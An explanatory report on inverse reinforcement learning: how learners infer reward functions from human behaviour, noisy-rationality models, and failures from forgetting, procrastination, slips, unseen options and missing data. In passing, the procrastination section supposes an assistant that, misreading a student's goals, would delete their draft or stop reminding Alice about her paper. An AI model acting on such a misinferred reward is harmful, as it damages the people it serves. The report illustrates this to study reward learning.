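# Inferring reward functions from imperfect and communicative human demonstrations

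## How a reward function is inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a person's goals from their behaviour. A learning system observes the person and works out a *reward function*, a rule that assigns each state of the world, or each action, a number for how much the person values it. The result depends heavily on what the system assumes about the person. In an example from an essay by Steinhardt and Evans for the AI Alignment Forum, someone walks from home to a café that has already closed. An observer who allows that the person didn't know the opening hours concludes that they wanted a drink, but one who assumes they did know has to find another explanation, perhaps that they wanted a walk. The essay gives other examples. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe that it does, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. Someone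 who keeps putting off writing a paper may not care about it, or may care a good deal and procrastinate.

Inferring goals from behaviour therefore requires an assumption about how goals turn into behaviour. In IRL this assumption is explicit, and this report calls it the *demonstrator model*. The learner is the system that infers the reward function, and the demonstrator is the person whose behaviour it observes, whether or not they mean to teach anything. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a complete demonstrator model would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. The models in use are much simpler.

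### States, policies and action values

The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act so as to collect reward. A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as a car's position and orientation. An *action* is something the person can do in that state, such as turning the wheel. A *policy* gives the action the person takes in each state, or the probability of each action. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for the policy that collects the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward function from the policy, or from a sample of the behaviour it produces.

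Rewards arrive at different times, so adding them up requires a rule for how much a delay matters. The usual rule is *discounting*, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.5, a reward of 8 counts as 4 when it is one step away and as 2 when it is two steps away.

The *action value*, written Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward the person can expect from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. It includes later rewards as well as the immediate one, so an unpleasant evening of revision can have a high action value if it improves an exam result.

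Suppose a person at a junction wants to reach either a café on the left or a park on the right. Reaching the place they want is worth 8 to them, and γ is 0.5. The correct turn gets them there in one step, and the wrong turn takes two. For someone who wants the café, turning left has an action value of 4 and turning right has an action value of 2. For someone who wants the park, these values are swapped. The correct turn is therefore worth 2 more than the wrong one for either goal.

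### Bayes' rule and noisy rationality

A learner that sees the person turn left can weigh the two goals with Bayes' rule:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) P(R)

Here P(R) is the prior, the probability the learner gave to reward function R before seeing any behaviour. P(behaviour | R) is the likelihood, how probable the behaviour would be if R were what the person valued. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The learner multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each candidate reward function, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

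The likelihood is the demonstrator model, which contains all the assumptions about how well people plan, what they know and how often they make mistakes. The prior describes what people tend to want. A learner that applies Bayes' rule correctly can still infer the wrong reward function if its likelihood describes a different sort of person from the one it is observing.

The simplest likelihood treats the person as perfect. Under that assumption one left turn rules out the park for good, and if the same person turns right the next day, no single goal fits what they did. Most researchers instead assume *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality:

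P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

The learner computes Q under the candidate reward function R. Every action keeps some probability, and the probability rises exponentially with the action's value. The *rationality parameter*, β, sets how steeply. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows they come ever closer to always choosing the best action. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built their likelihood on this formula, and described the parameter as the degree of confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose valuable actions. Their reasons for the exponential were modest: it met their assumptions and was easy to work with. (A maximum-entropy argument has since given a close relative of the formula a firmer derivation.)

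At the junction, let β be 1 and let the prior be even. A person who wants the café turns left with probability exp(4) / (exp(4) + exp(2)), which is 0.88, and a person who wants the park turns left with probability 0.12. So one left turn raises the probability of the café from 0.5 to 0.88, and a second takes it to 0.98. Only the gap of 2 between the action values matters here, and adding the same amount to both would change nothing. The choice of β matters a great deal:

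| Observed turns | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One left | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| Two left | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | above 0.9999 |
| One left, one right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

*Probability that the person wants the café, starting from an even prior.*

The result also depends on the prior. A learner that initially gave the café a probability of 0.2 would reach 0.65 after one left turn at β = 1.

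The learner combines two turns by multiplying their likelihoods. To justify this, Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator follows a fixed policy, one that does not change with what the demonstrator has done or seen before. They also assume that the demonstrator is trying to collect reward throughout rather than, for instance, exploring. A newcomer still finding their way around town breaks both assumptions.

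Real problems have far more than two candidate reward functions, so the learner needs a prior over a whole space of them. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior that favours values near zero when most states probably don't matter to the person, and one that favours extreme values when a few goal states probably matter a lot. The learner can then average the candidates, weighted by their probability, and plan for that average. Ramachandran and Amir prove that this minimises the expected loss from not knowing the true reward function. After one left turn at the junction, the average reward is about 7 for the café and 1 for the park, so a learner designed to help would head left. The guarantee holds only if the probabilities are right, which again depends on the likelihood.

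### Where the method comes from

In 1998, Stuart Russell posed the problem of determining the reward function an agent is optimising from measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms for this problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). They assumed the observed behaviour was optimal and looked for a reward function that made it so while separating the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones.

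Ramachandran and Amir dropped the assumption that the demonstrator is infallible. Their Bayesian method includes Ng and Russell's as a special case, in which the demonstrator is optimal, the learner knows the entire policy, and the prior favours rewards near zero. They compared the two methods on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using two simulated demonstrators. One had learned its policy by trial and error and stopped slightly short of the optimum, and the other planned slightly too few steps ahead. In both cases, the Bayesian method came substantially closer to the true reward function, and the policies it produced lost less value. This is decent evidence that allowing for noise works better than assuming perfection, even when the errors are not random noise. But both demonstrators were nearly optimal programs, so the test was easier than one using human behaviour would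 be.

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) still uses Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood directly, and extends the method to data from several demonstrators.

Psychologists arrived at much the same mathematics while trying to explain how people infer each other's goals. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed that people do this by running a model of rational planning backwards. The paper applies Bayes' rule to goals instead of reward functions, using the same exponential formula with the same β. In its first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move partway through a simple maze containing three marked goals, then rated how likely each goal was. Their ratings depended on what else the dot could have done. When the dot went around a wall that had a gap in it, participants rated the goal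 straight through the gap as less likely, but the same path did not count against that goal when the wall was solid.

The model that did best allowed the dot's goal to change now and then, and its predictions correlated at 0.97 with people's ratings, compared with 0.82 for a model with one fixed goal. The fixed-goal model could account for a detour only as noise, so it fitted best with a low β of 0.5, against 2.0 for the better model. A learner with too narrow a range of explanations for people's behaviour can therefore mistake purposeful behaviour for sloppiness. However, a crude rule that used only the dot's latest movement scored 0.96, so most of the animations did not really distinguish inverse planning from a much simpler method. A second experiment, in which people judged the dot's earlier goals in hindsight, separated the models further, with correlations of 0.95 for changing goals,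 0.91 for the crude rule and 0.57 for a fixed goal. These results concern how observers interpret movement. They are not evidence that real people choose their actions in a noisily rational way, because the experimenters drew the paths themselves.

### Why infer a reward function at all

A learner could copy the demonstrator's actions instead of inferring a reward function, which is simpler and often works. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, explain the drawback with the example of a robot learning from an expert's routes how to drive across a city quickly. A robot that copies may learn to turn right at a particular intersection, but it does not learn what to do at an intersection the expert never visited. Small copying errors make this worse because they accumulate and carry the robot into situations the demonstrations do not cover. A robot that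 has inferred a preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan a route through streets it has never seen. Inferring the preference also helps when the robot's body differs from the demonstrator's, since the best actions for one may not be the best for the other.

A reward function also lets the learner do better than the person it learns from. The café-goer at the junction turns left 88 per cent of the time. A learner that copied this behaviour exactly would turn the wrong way on 12 per cent of its trips, but one that has inferred the goal can turn left every time.

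Whether the inferred reward function has to be the *true* one depends on the purpose. Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function. That is enough for imitation. Skalse and Abate instead want to find out what a person actually prefers, and for that purpose a reward function that merely reproduces the person's behaviour can be badly wrong.

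### Ambiguity and a wrong demonstrator model

Even with a perfect demonstrator model and unlimited data, the learner could still infer the wrong reward function, because several reward functions can fit the same behaviour. For example, every policy is optimal if all rewards are zero, and doubling all the rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng and Russell called this *degeneracy* and treated it as the central difficulty. Ramachandran and Amir give an example with four states, in which the demonstrator keeps returning to one state. From there, the demonstrator's preferred action leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to each of two others with probability 0.3. The demonstrator may value the first state itself, or may return to it only to reach one of the other two.

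Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) stress that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not remove this ambiguity. They also show that a learner can reduce it by observing the same person, with the same reward function, in sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors, at least if the person's choices are random in a particular, mathematically convenient way. A learner that sees someone turn left at the junction cannot tell whether they want the café or the bookshop next door, but it could find out by watching them after the café moves across town.

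Skalse and Abate show that under each of the standard demonstrator models, the ambiguity is harmless as long as the learner uses the inferred reward function in the environment where it observed the behaviour. There is no such guarantee in a new environment. This matters because a large part of the reason for inferring a reward function is to use it in new environments.

Misspecification, a separate problem from ambiguity, occurs when the process that produced the behaviour is not the one the learner assumes. The learner can then rule out the true reward function, and more data can make it more certain of a wrong one. Under ambiguity alone, the true reward function is still among the candidates that fit, and the learner's probabilities stay spread over them.

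Suppose several tourists all want coffee and trust the same misprinted map, which shows the café on the right and the park on the left when the reverse is true. Three of them reach the junction and turn right. With β = 1 and an even prior, a learner that assumes the tourists know the town assigns a probability of 0.998 to the park as their goal, while a learner that accounts for the misprint assigns 0.998 to the café. Both learners use the same rule and predict the right turns equally well, so the turns alone cannot show which learner's assumption about the tourists is correct.

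## Behaviour that reveals goals without achieving them well

The tourists with the misprinted map all go wrong in the same direction and for the same reason. Noisy rationality cannot represent *systematic errors* like this one because it treats every departure from the best action as random. A learner that assumes noisy rationality can lower β, which treats the tourists' choices as more random and discards much of what their behaviour reveals. Or it can change the reward function until the behaviour looks sensible, and wrongly infer that they wanted to go to the park.

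No single correction can account for flawed behaviour, because errors arise at many points between wanting something and getting it. *What are biases anyway*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that the word "bias" covers several kinds of mathematical object. Limited computation replaces part of the procedure a person uses to predict consequences. Weakness of will changes the weights inside the reward function, and a prejudice has the same form as a preference. A formula designed for one of these may be unable to express the others.

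### False beliefs and unnoticed hazards

To explain the walk to the closed café, a learner has to estimate what the person believed as well as what they wanted, and beliefs change as people learn and forget. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who keeps forgetting their passwords and resetting them. A learner that sees only the key presses and assumes the person has a perfect memory might infer that the person's goal is to reset passwords.

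*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models forgetting directly. Its simulated person stores observations in a memory that decays, forms a belief from what remains, and acts almost optimally given that belief. Someone who forgets like this might search several unlikely places for a lost phone and still be acting sensibly given what they remember. In the test task, the simulated person sees an object in one room and must remember it to walk to the matching arm of a T-shaped maze. After observing fewer than 100 steps, a learner could infer how badly the person's memory decayed. However, the learner already knew the task, the layout and the form of the forgetting, whereas with a real person the goal would also be unknown.

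People also overlook things they would take into account if they noticed them. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) suggests that someone who has mostly driven in southern California may ignore ice on the road. It would be easy, but wrong, to infer that this driver enjoys driving on ice.

The paper tests whether ordinary IRL can describe such a driver's behaviour, regardless of the motive it infers. In a simple grid, a simulated car receives a reward of 100 for reaching its destination and loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone or 100 for hitting a parked car. Ice carries no penalty, but the car slips sideways on it with probability 0.4. Banerjee and colleagues generated 100 trips by a driver who tends to ignore ice. They gave the learner the true rewards and let it fit a discount rate, a rate of purely random choices,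 an extra reward for driving over ice between cones, and β. The best-fitting model still matched the driver poorly. It was noisier, sometimes failed to reach the destination, and mostly crossed only one of two ice patches that the driver had crossed about equally often.

The researchers picked this one scenario to show that the failure can happen, so it doesn't tell us how common the failure is. But *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a general reason to expect trouble. It proves that none of the standard demonstrator models is robust to a wrong assumption about how actions change the world, or about the discount rate. For example, a driver who ignores ice plans as if the road were dry, while the learner assumes the driver is planning for the icy road.

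### Plans that fall short

Someone with accurate beliefs can still fail to think far enough ahead. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2021), Alanqary, Lin and colleagues showed people animations of a character in a maze with three gems, some behind locked doors. Each key can be used only once. In one animation, the character wants the red gem, which lies behind two doors. It uses a key on the nearer door without collecting the others it needs, and gets stuck at the next door.

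The 18 participants in the analysis recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, even though they could see that the character would never reach it. At that moment, a noisily rational model instead lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of the yellow gem, the only one the character could still reach without a key. The model assumes that the character has considered every possible sequence of moves, and such a character would be unlikely to waste the key if it wanted the red gem.

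Here the learner needs to assume a limit on how far ahead the person looks. Alanqary and colleagues propose a model that searches a few steps ahead, acts on the partial plan and then searches again. Its inferences correlated at 0.87 with people's judgements across the 16 animations. Because the characters were scripted, these judgements show how people interpret short-sighted behaviour but provide little evidence of how often people plan this way.

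In a second experiment, in which the character spelled words with lettered blocks, the noisily rational model matched people's judgements well even when the character planned badly. Alanqary and colleagues suspect this is because those mistakes took only one or two moves to undo. The model did much worse when the character got the goal itself wrong. After the character stacked "paer", people inferred that it was trying to spell "pear", but the model rated words such as "reap" as more likely because they took fewer moves to reach from that arrangement.

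The *planning fallacy*, people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, causes a different problem. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. It would be absurd to infer that the student wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline. Yet a noisily rational learner cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. The learner needs to know which way people usually err, and no value of β can supply that because noise has no direction.

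### Procrastination

People's preferences can also change just because time passes. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days. Thirty days later, some of the same people take $100 now over $110 tomorrow. Ordinary discounting rules this out because each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same γ.

*Hyperbolic discounting* allows the reversal. It divides the value of a reward t days away by 1 + kt, where k measures impatience. If k is 0.2, $110 tomorrow is worth about $92 today, less than $100 today. Seen from 30 days earlier, the $110 is worth $15.28 and the $100 only $14.29, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum but takes the $100 when it becomes available.

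Steinhardt and Evans use this to model procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, with a penalty of 1, or waits, with no penalty. If she works, she later receives a reward R for completing the task, minus a tiny amount that grows with each day of delay. After the deadline she can no longer earn the reward. The learner knows the penalty for working, observes her choice each day and infers R. Alice waits for eight days and works on the ninth.

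The essay compares two learners. The noise-only learner assumes that Alice is noisily rational, with an unknown β. The discounting learner allows that she may be noisily rational or a hyperbolic discounter, with an unknown degree of discounting. After Alice has waited six days, the noise-only learner assigns a very high probability to R being below 1, meaning that she doesn't care enough about the task to do it. The discounting learner never assigns this a high probability. When Alice finally works, the noise-only learner's estimate of R jumps back to just above its prior mean.

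Suppose Alice never chooses randomly. She gains nothing from delay, so she does the task on the first day if R is above 1 and never does it if R is below 1. Six days of waiting are therefore what we would expect if she makes no errors and doesn't care about the task. If she chose by coin flip, six waits in a row would have a probability of only 1 in 64. The noise-only learner therefore concludes that she doesn't care.

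Then she works. An error-free Alice who was indifferent to the task would not work, and one who cared would not have waited eight days, so the noise-only learner can explain her behaviour only by assuming a great deal of noise. In the extreme case of β = 0, eight waits followed by a day of work have a probability of 1 in 512 whatever R is, so observing them leaves the prior over R unchanged. When the learner assumes this much noise, it learns almost nothing about how much Alice wanted to complete the task, even though it watched her do so.

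A hyperbolic discounter also behaves this way. Suppose k is 1, R is 2.5, the reward arrives one day after the work, and the cost of delay is small enough to ignore. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2, or 0.25, to Alice. Working tomorrow seems to be worth −1/2 + 2.5/3, or 0.33, so she waits. The next day she gets the same answer and waits again. On the ninth day she must work or get nothing, so she works. This Alice values the finished task at 2.5 times the cost of doing it.

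The noise-only learner does the most harm before the deadline. An assistant relying on that learner's estimate on day six would have stopped reminding Alice about the paper. According to Steinhardt and Evans, the gap between the two learners is larger when the deadline is further away.

People who discount hyperbolically differ in how well they foresee their own impatience, so an observer has to model this too. Alice is *naive* in this calculation, because she expects to keep to her plan tomorrow. A *sophisticated* discounter would know that she won't. In a navigation example by Shah and colleagues, a naive discounter heading for a large reward stops at a smaller one on the way, while a sophisticated one takes a longer and more dangerous route to avoid being tempted. An observer who assumed stable preferences might think that the sophisticated discounter disliked the smaller reward.

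Assuming procrastination where there is none also causes mistakes. Alice and the graduate student both finish late, but Alice puts the work off, while the student misjudges how long it takes. Shah and colleagues point out that a learner that treated the student as a hyperbolic discounter might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing for their own sake. An assistant acting on this inference could delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

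### Slips, unfamiliar controls and reflexes

People sometimes make a sound plan but make a mistake in carrying it out. Alanqary and colleagues give an example of how observers distinguish these mistakes from errors in planning. Someone who takes one step out of the house and turns back for their keys seems to have made a mistake in carrying out the plan, while someone who walks all the way to the bus stop first probably forgot to plan for the keys.

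Noisy rationality handles slips badly because it assumes that errors are less likely the more reward they lose. In the junction example, the correct turn is worth 2 more than the wrong one. With β = 3, the model makes the person e^6, or about 403, times as likely to take the correct turn. One wrong turn therefore shifts the odds by a factor of 403 towards the wrong goal.

Now suppose the person always intends the best action but sometimes presses keys at random, so that a tenth of their two-way choices are coin flips. Half of those flips match the intended choice, so the person makes that choice 95 per cent of the time and the other 5 per cent of the time. One wrong move shifts the odds by a factor of 0.95/0.05, or 19. Noise in their deliberate choices would make this factor smaller, so 19 is the maximum for a single move.

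| Difference in value between the two actions | Noisy rationality, β = 3 | Noisy rationality, β = 1.47 | Random slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 19 |
| 2 | 403 | 19 | 19 |
| 4 | about 163,000 | about 360 | 19 |

*Factor by which one observed move shifts the odds between two goals.*

Choosing a lower β doesn't solve the problem. At β = 1.47 the two models give the same odds for a difference of 2, but the noisily rational learner still gives too little weight to low-stakes choices and too much to high-stakes ones. Suppose someone steering a wheelchair towards the café makes four small choices, each worth 0.5 more if the café is the goal, and then slips at the junction. With β = 3, the four correct choices bring the odds to 403 to 1 in favour of the café, and the slip brings them back to even. With a model that allows for slips, the odds after the same five choices are still 6,859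 to 1.

People probably take more care when more is at stake, so noisy rationality is partly right about deliberate choices. It is much less plausible for slips such as hitting the wrong key. In both of their experiments, Alanqary and colleagues' model best matched people's judgements when it made an unintended move 5 per cent of the time, the lowest rate they tried. With only two possible moves, that rate gives the same factor of 19.

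A person using unfamiliar controls may also intend the wrong input. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, studied a sip-and-puff interface, which lets people with severe motor impairments operate a machine by breathing through a straw. A hard sip, a soft sip, a hard puff and a soft puff each give a different command. The same straw both moves the robot and switches the direction of movement it controls, so a misjudged breath can do something very different from what the user intended. A learner that assumes every command was intended will infer that the user wanted that result.

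Gopinath and colleagues separate two causes of wrong commands, misremembering the controls and slipping while using them, and measure how often each user makes each error. They tested memory by showing users an action and asking which breath would produce it, and tested for slips by naming a breath and asking users to perform it. The system combines both error rates with information about the task to infer the intended action, and steps in only when the inference is fairly certain. In a study with ten people, this reduced the time they needed, the number of switches and their frustration. In simulations, the system helped less when users often misremembered the controls.

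With a reflex, the learner must first determine whether the movement counts as an action at all. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video of a pilot who reflexively hits back when someone attacks him in the cockpit. A learner that treats the blow as a choice may infer that the pilot values hurting people. To avoid this, it would need some account of the mental processes behind the movement, which it never observes. When off-the-shelf software labels the actions in a video, its labels determine what counts as an action without anyone having examined the question.

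### Options the person did not have or did not notice

A choice is evidence of a preference only relative to the alternatives. If a learner wrongly believes that someone could have taken an action, it may infer that they wanted to avoid it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts in it. If a learner assumes the shopper saw both packets, it concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

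The assumed options enter through the bottom of the noisy rationality formula:

P(c | R, C) = exp(β R(c)) / Σ exp(β R(c′))

Here c is the shopper's choice, C is the set of options, R(c) is the reward from that choice, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. If the flashy packet is the only option in C, its probability is 1 under every reward function, and the learner can infer nothing about packaging from the purchase. Once the learner adds the cheaper packet to C, the same purchase becomes evidence that the shopper prefers the flashy one.

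Freedman and colleagues classified the mistakes a learner can make about which options a person had. They considered whether the learner's set leaves out options the person had, adds options they lacked, or does both, and whether the best option overall was available to the person. In four simulated grids containing lava, a simulated person showed the best route in their own set, and a learner inferred from it how the person felt about lava and about taking longer. They measured *regret*, the reward lost by assuming the wrong set instead of the correct one. Negative regret means that the mistake helped.

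| Learner's set compared with the person's | Was the best option open to the person? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves some out | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds some | Yes | −0.04 |
| Leaves some out and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds some | No | 0.23 |
| Leaves some out and adds others | No | 2.06 |

*Results from 24 simulated cases in each row, from Freedman and colleagues.*

The mistakes in the top three rows were harmless on average. This is proven for the top two. When the best option is in both sets, the person makes the same choice from either, so swapping the sets turns a loss into a gain of the same size. If both arrangements are equally likely, the expected regret is zero. That result doesn't apply to a learner that always errs the same way. Leaving options out tended to make the learner overconfident, and adding them tended to make it underconfident.

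The severe cases are in the bottom row. For example, a person who can choose only between two long routes through lava takes the slightly better one. If every other route in the learner's set is shorter and crosses less lava, the learner infers that the person likes lava and long journeys, the opposite of the truth. This can't happen when the learner's set includes everything the person could have done, because the set contains at least one route that the person rejected as worse. The median regret was zero in every row, and the average of 2.06 comes from a few severe cases, with regret as high as 24.7.

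Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that a learner should err towards assuming too many options. That makes the worst outcome less likely, but it isn't safe. In another simulation, the person considers only routes that end at the goal, perhaps because "goal" suggests an end point. The learner also considers a route that avoids the lava and never reaches the goal. Including that route produced a regret of 0.67, well above the average for mistakes of this kind. The peanut learner also assumes too many options. Most of the evidence here comes from randomly chosen sets of options and people who always choose the best option in their set, so the ranking of mistakes is more trustworthy than the regret figures.

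### Information missing from the record

Sometimes the person acts well but the data are incomplete. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) imagine doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. The doctors are always right, but the data don't include blood pressure. A standard learner therefore infers that B is the better treatment and that doctors choose badly in 25 per cent of cases.

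Noisy rationality fits this record perfectly. It only has to make B three times as likely as A, which it does when β times the difference in value is about 1.1. Checking the fit therefore would not reveal the error, and a system that acted on the inferred reward function would give B to the patients who need A.

Benac and colleagues estimate how much missing information it would take to explain the doctors' decisions, without trying to recover the information itself. Their method first runs ordinary IRL on the recorded data and holds the resulting reward function fixed. Then, separately for each patient, it looks for the smallest adjustments to the reward that make the doctors' actions look close to optimal. The total size of these adjustments is a measure of how much the record may lack.

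In simulated navigation tasks, this measure was 1.2 and 1.1 when the researchers hid one yes-or-no fact from the learner, and 2.7 when they hid two. It also gave sensible results on real records of intensive care patients with low blood pressure. The measure was 13.7 with only the time of each decision, 13.6 after adding variables that hardly predicted treatment, and 5.6 with all the recorded variables.

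The adjustments also raised the share of treatment decisions that the model matched, from 63 to 89 per cent with all the variables. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a method that can adjust the reward for each patient should fit better. The approach also assumes that the doctors are competent. If a quarter of them really had chosen badly, it would attribute their mistakes to missing information, and the data alone can't show which explanation is right.

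Records can also stop too soon to show a person's goal. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who reads course notes online most days. A web company's logs may well include the reading, but they are less likely to include the exam or internship it led to. A learner with only the logs could easily mistake studying for a hobby. To avoid this mistake, it would need a long record of one person's life, offline as well as online, but most available data consists of short snapshots of many people.

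### Acting in order to show

People sometimes act to show someone else what they are doing or what they want, rather than just to get something done. A parent teaching a child to tie a shoelace goes slowly, makes the loops too big and may undo the knot to start again. This is a poor way to fasten a shoe, and a learner that assumed the parent was only trying to fasten it might infer that the parent likes big loops and dislikes tied shoes. The same behaviour is very informative to a learner that knows it is a *pedagogic demonstration*, which the parent has chosen partly for what an observer will learn from it.

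## The case for assuming people are noisily rational

Most researchers use noisy rationality to model forgetting, procrastination, slips and teaching, even though each seems to call for its own demonstrator model. They have good reasons: noisy rationality has one parameter, needs no theory of why people go wrong, and works on road networks covering the whole world. Another argument for using it is that the learner has so little information about the person.

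### The least committed model

The argument comes from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), which describes each path through an environment by its *features*, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. It assumes that the person's reward for a path is a weighted sum of these features. The weights are unknown, but the learner can compute the average of each feature across the demonstrations. It then looks for a probability distribution over paths that has the same averages.

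Usually many distributions match the observed averages. Suppose three routes to work contain zero, one and two awkward turns, and a driver makes 0.5 awkward turns per trip on average. The driver might split their trips evenly between the first two routes, or take the first route three times in four and the third route otherwise. Each of these distributions rules out one route, which the learner has no reason to do from the average alone. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the highest *entropy*, which spreads probability as evenly as the averages allow. In this example, it gives the three routes probabilities of 61.6, 26.8 and 11.6 per cent.

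Each extra turn multiplies the probability by the same factor, 0.43. This follows from the mathematics of maximising entropy, −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), while holding the feature averages fixed. The standard technique attaches one number to each average, collected here in the list θ. At the maximum, log P(ζ) must equal θ·f_ζ plus a constant, and so:

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ)

Here ζ is a path, f_ζ lists its features, θ·f_ζ is their weighted sum, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The numbers in θ act as the reward weights, so the exponential rule follows without any psychological assumption. In the example θ is −0.83, so each awkward turn lowers the reward by 0.83. There is no separate β because the size of θ already sets how strongly the person favors paths with higher reward.

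Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also applies to this method. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, a learner that matches the person's average for each feature collects as much reward as the person did, whether or not the person is noisily rational. This is a strong point in favour of the model, but the learner is only guaranteed to do as well as the demonstrator did, mistakes included, and only in the environment where the demonstrations took place.

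To fit the weights, the learner raises a feature's weight if the demonstrations contain more of that feature than the model predicts, lowers it if they contain less, and stops when the two match. When each action has only one possible outcome, this search can't get stuck on a second-best answer. The learner can compute the predicted averages by working backwards from the destination, without listing every path. For uncertain outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation.

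### Why it works for route choice

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 12 weeks of trips by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, over a network of more than 300,000 road segments. Given the start and end of a trip, the model predicted a route that shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took. The fastest route shared 72.4 per cent, and the route predicted by a model with noise in each action, like Ramachandran and Amir's, shared 77.7 per cent at best.

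*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applied the same family of methods to 110 million training routes on a worldwide network with 200 million states. The final model exactly matched 49.6 per cent of drivers' routes, compared with 42.8 per cent for travel times plus hand-tuned penalties. The researchers also compared several demonstrator models in nine metropolitan areas:

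| Demonstrator model | Linear reward function | Best reward function tried |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 42.4 | 48.5 |
| Noise in each action | 45.2 | 49.9 |
| Noise over whole paths (maximum entropy) | 45.2 | 50.1 |
| Noise in the first steps, then the best path | 45.5 | 50.3 |

*Percentage of driving routes that each model matched exactly.*

Allowing for noise clearly helped, but the choice of noisy model made little difference. A more detailed reward function improved accuracy by about five points, far more than switching between noisy models did. In this domain, then, effort would probably be better spent on describing the roads than on modelling human error. The mixed model in the last row also trained 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy. The researchers suggest that it may be closer to how people plan, weighing every path over a short distance and considering the rest only roughly.

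Route choice suits the model unusually well. The learner is given the destination, the map and the available turns, most drivers get where they are going, and there are millions of examples. The model is also tested on predicting routes, which is easier than finding out what drivers want. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model compensated by giving that road a large bonus. This fixed the route, but the bonus reflects an error in the map, not a preference of the drivers. The data came from people with navigation switched on, so some may have just followed its suggestions.

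### The same rule for other feedback

Demonstrations are only one source of evidence about what someone wants. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that the same rule covers many others. The learner needs to specify two things: the options the person was choosing from, and a *grounding*, which translates each option into robot behaviour that the reward function can evaluate. The rule is then the one given earlier for the shopper's choice of peanuts, with the grounding, ψ, added:

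P(c | R, C) ∝ exp(β R(ψ(c)))

When someone switches a robot off, for example, their options are to switch it off or do nothing. Switching it off corresponds to the robot's path so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing corresponds to the path the robot would have completed. The learner can infer that the person preferred the first path to the second. When someone pushes a robot arm, their options are all the pushes they could have given, and each corresponds to a smoothly adjusted version of the arm's planned path.

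In the simplest case, the person compares two behaviours, A and B, and picks one. They pick A with probability exp(βR(A)) / (exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))). Developers of language models use this rule, known as the Bradley–Terry model, to train a reward model on people's choices between two responses.

Every kind of feedback gives a likelihood of the same form, so a learner can combine different kinds by multiplying their likelihoods, with a separate β for each kind. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses this approach to model six kinds of feedback. No rival demonstrator model handles nearly as many. But when the person doesn't choose from an explicit list, the learner has to guess what the options were. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to worse inferences, and Freedman and colleagues' lava experiments later showed this. Multiplying the likelihoods also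 assumes that, given the reward function, each piece of feedback is independent of the rest.

### What β can absorb

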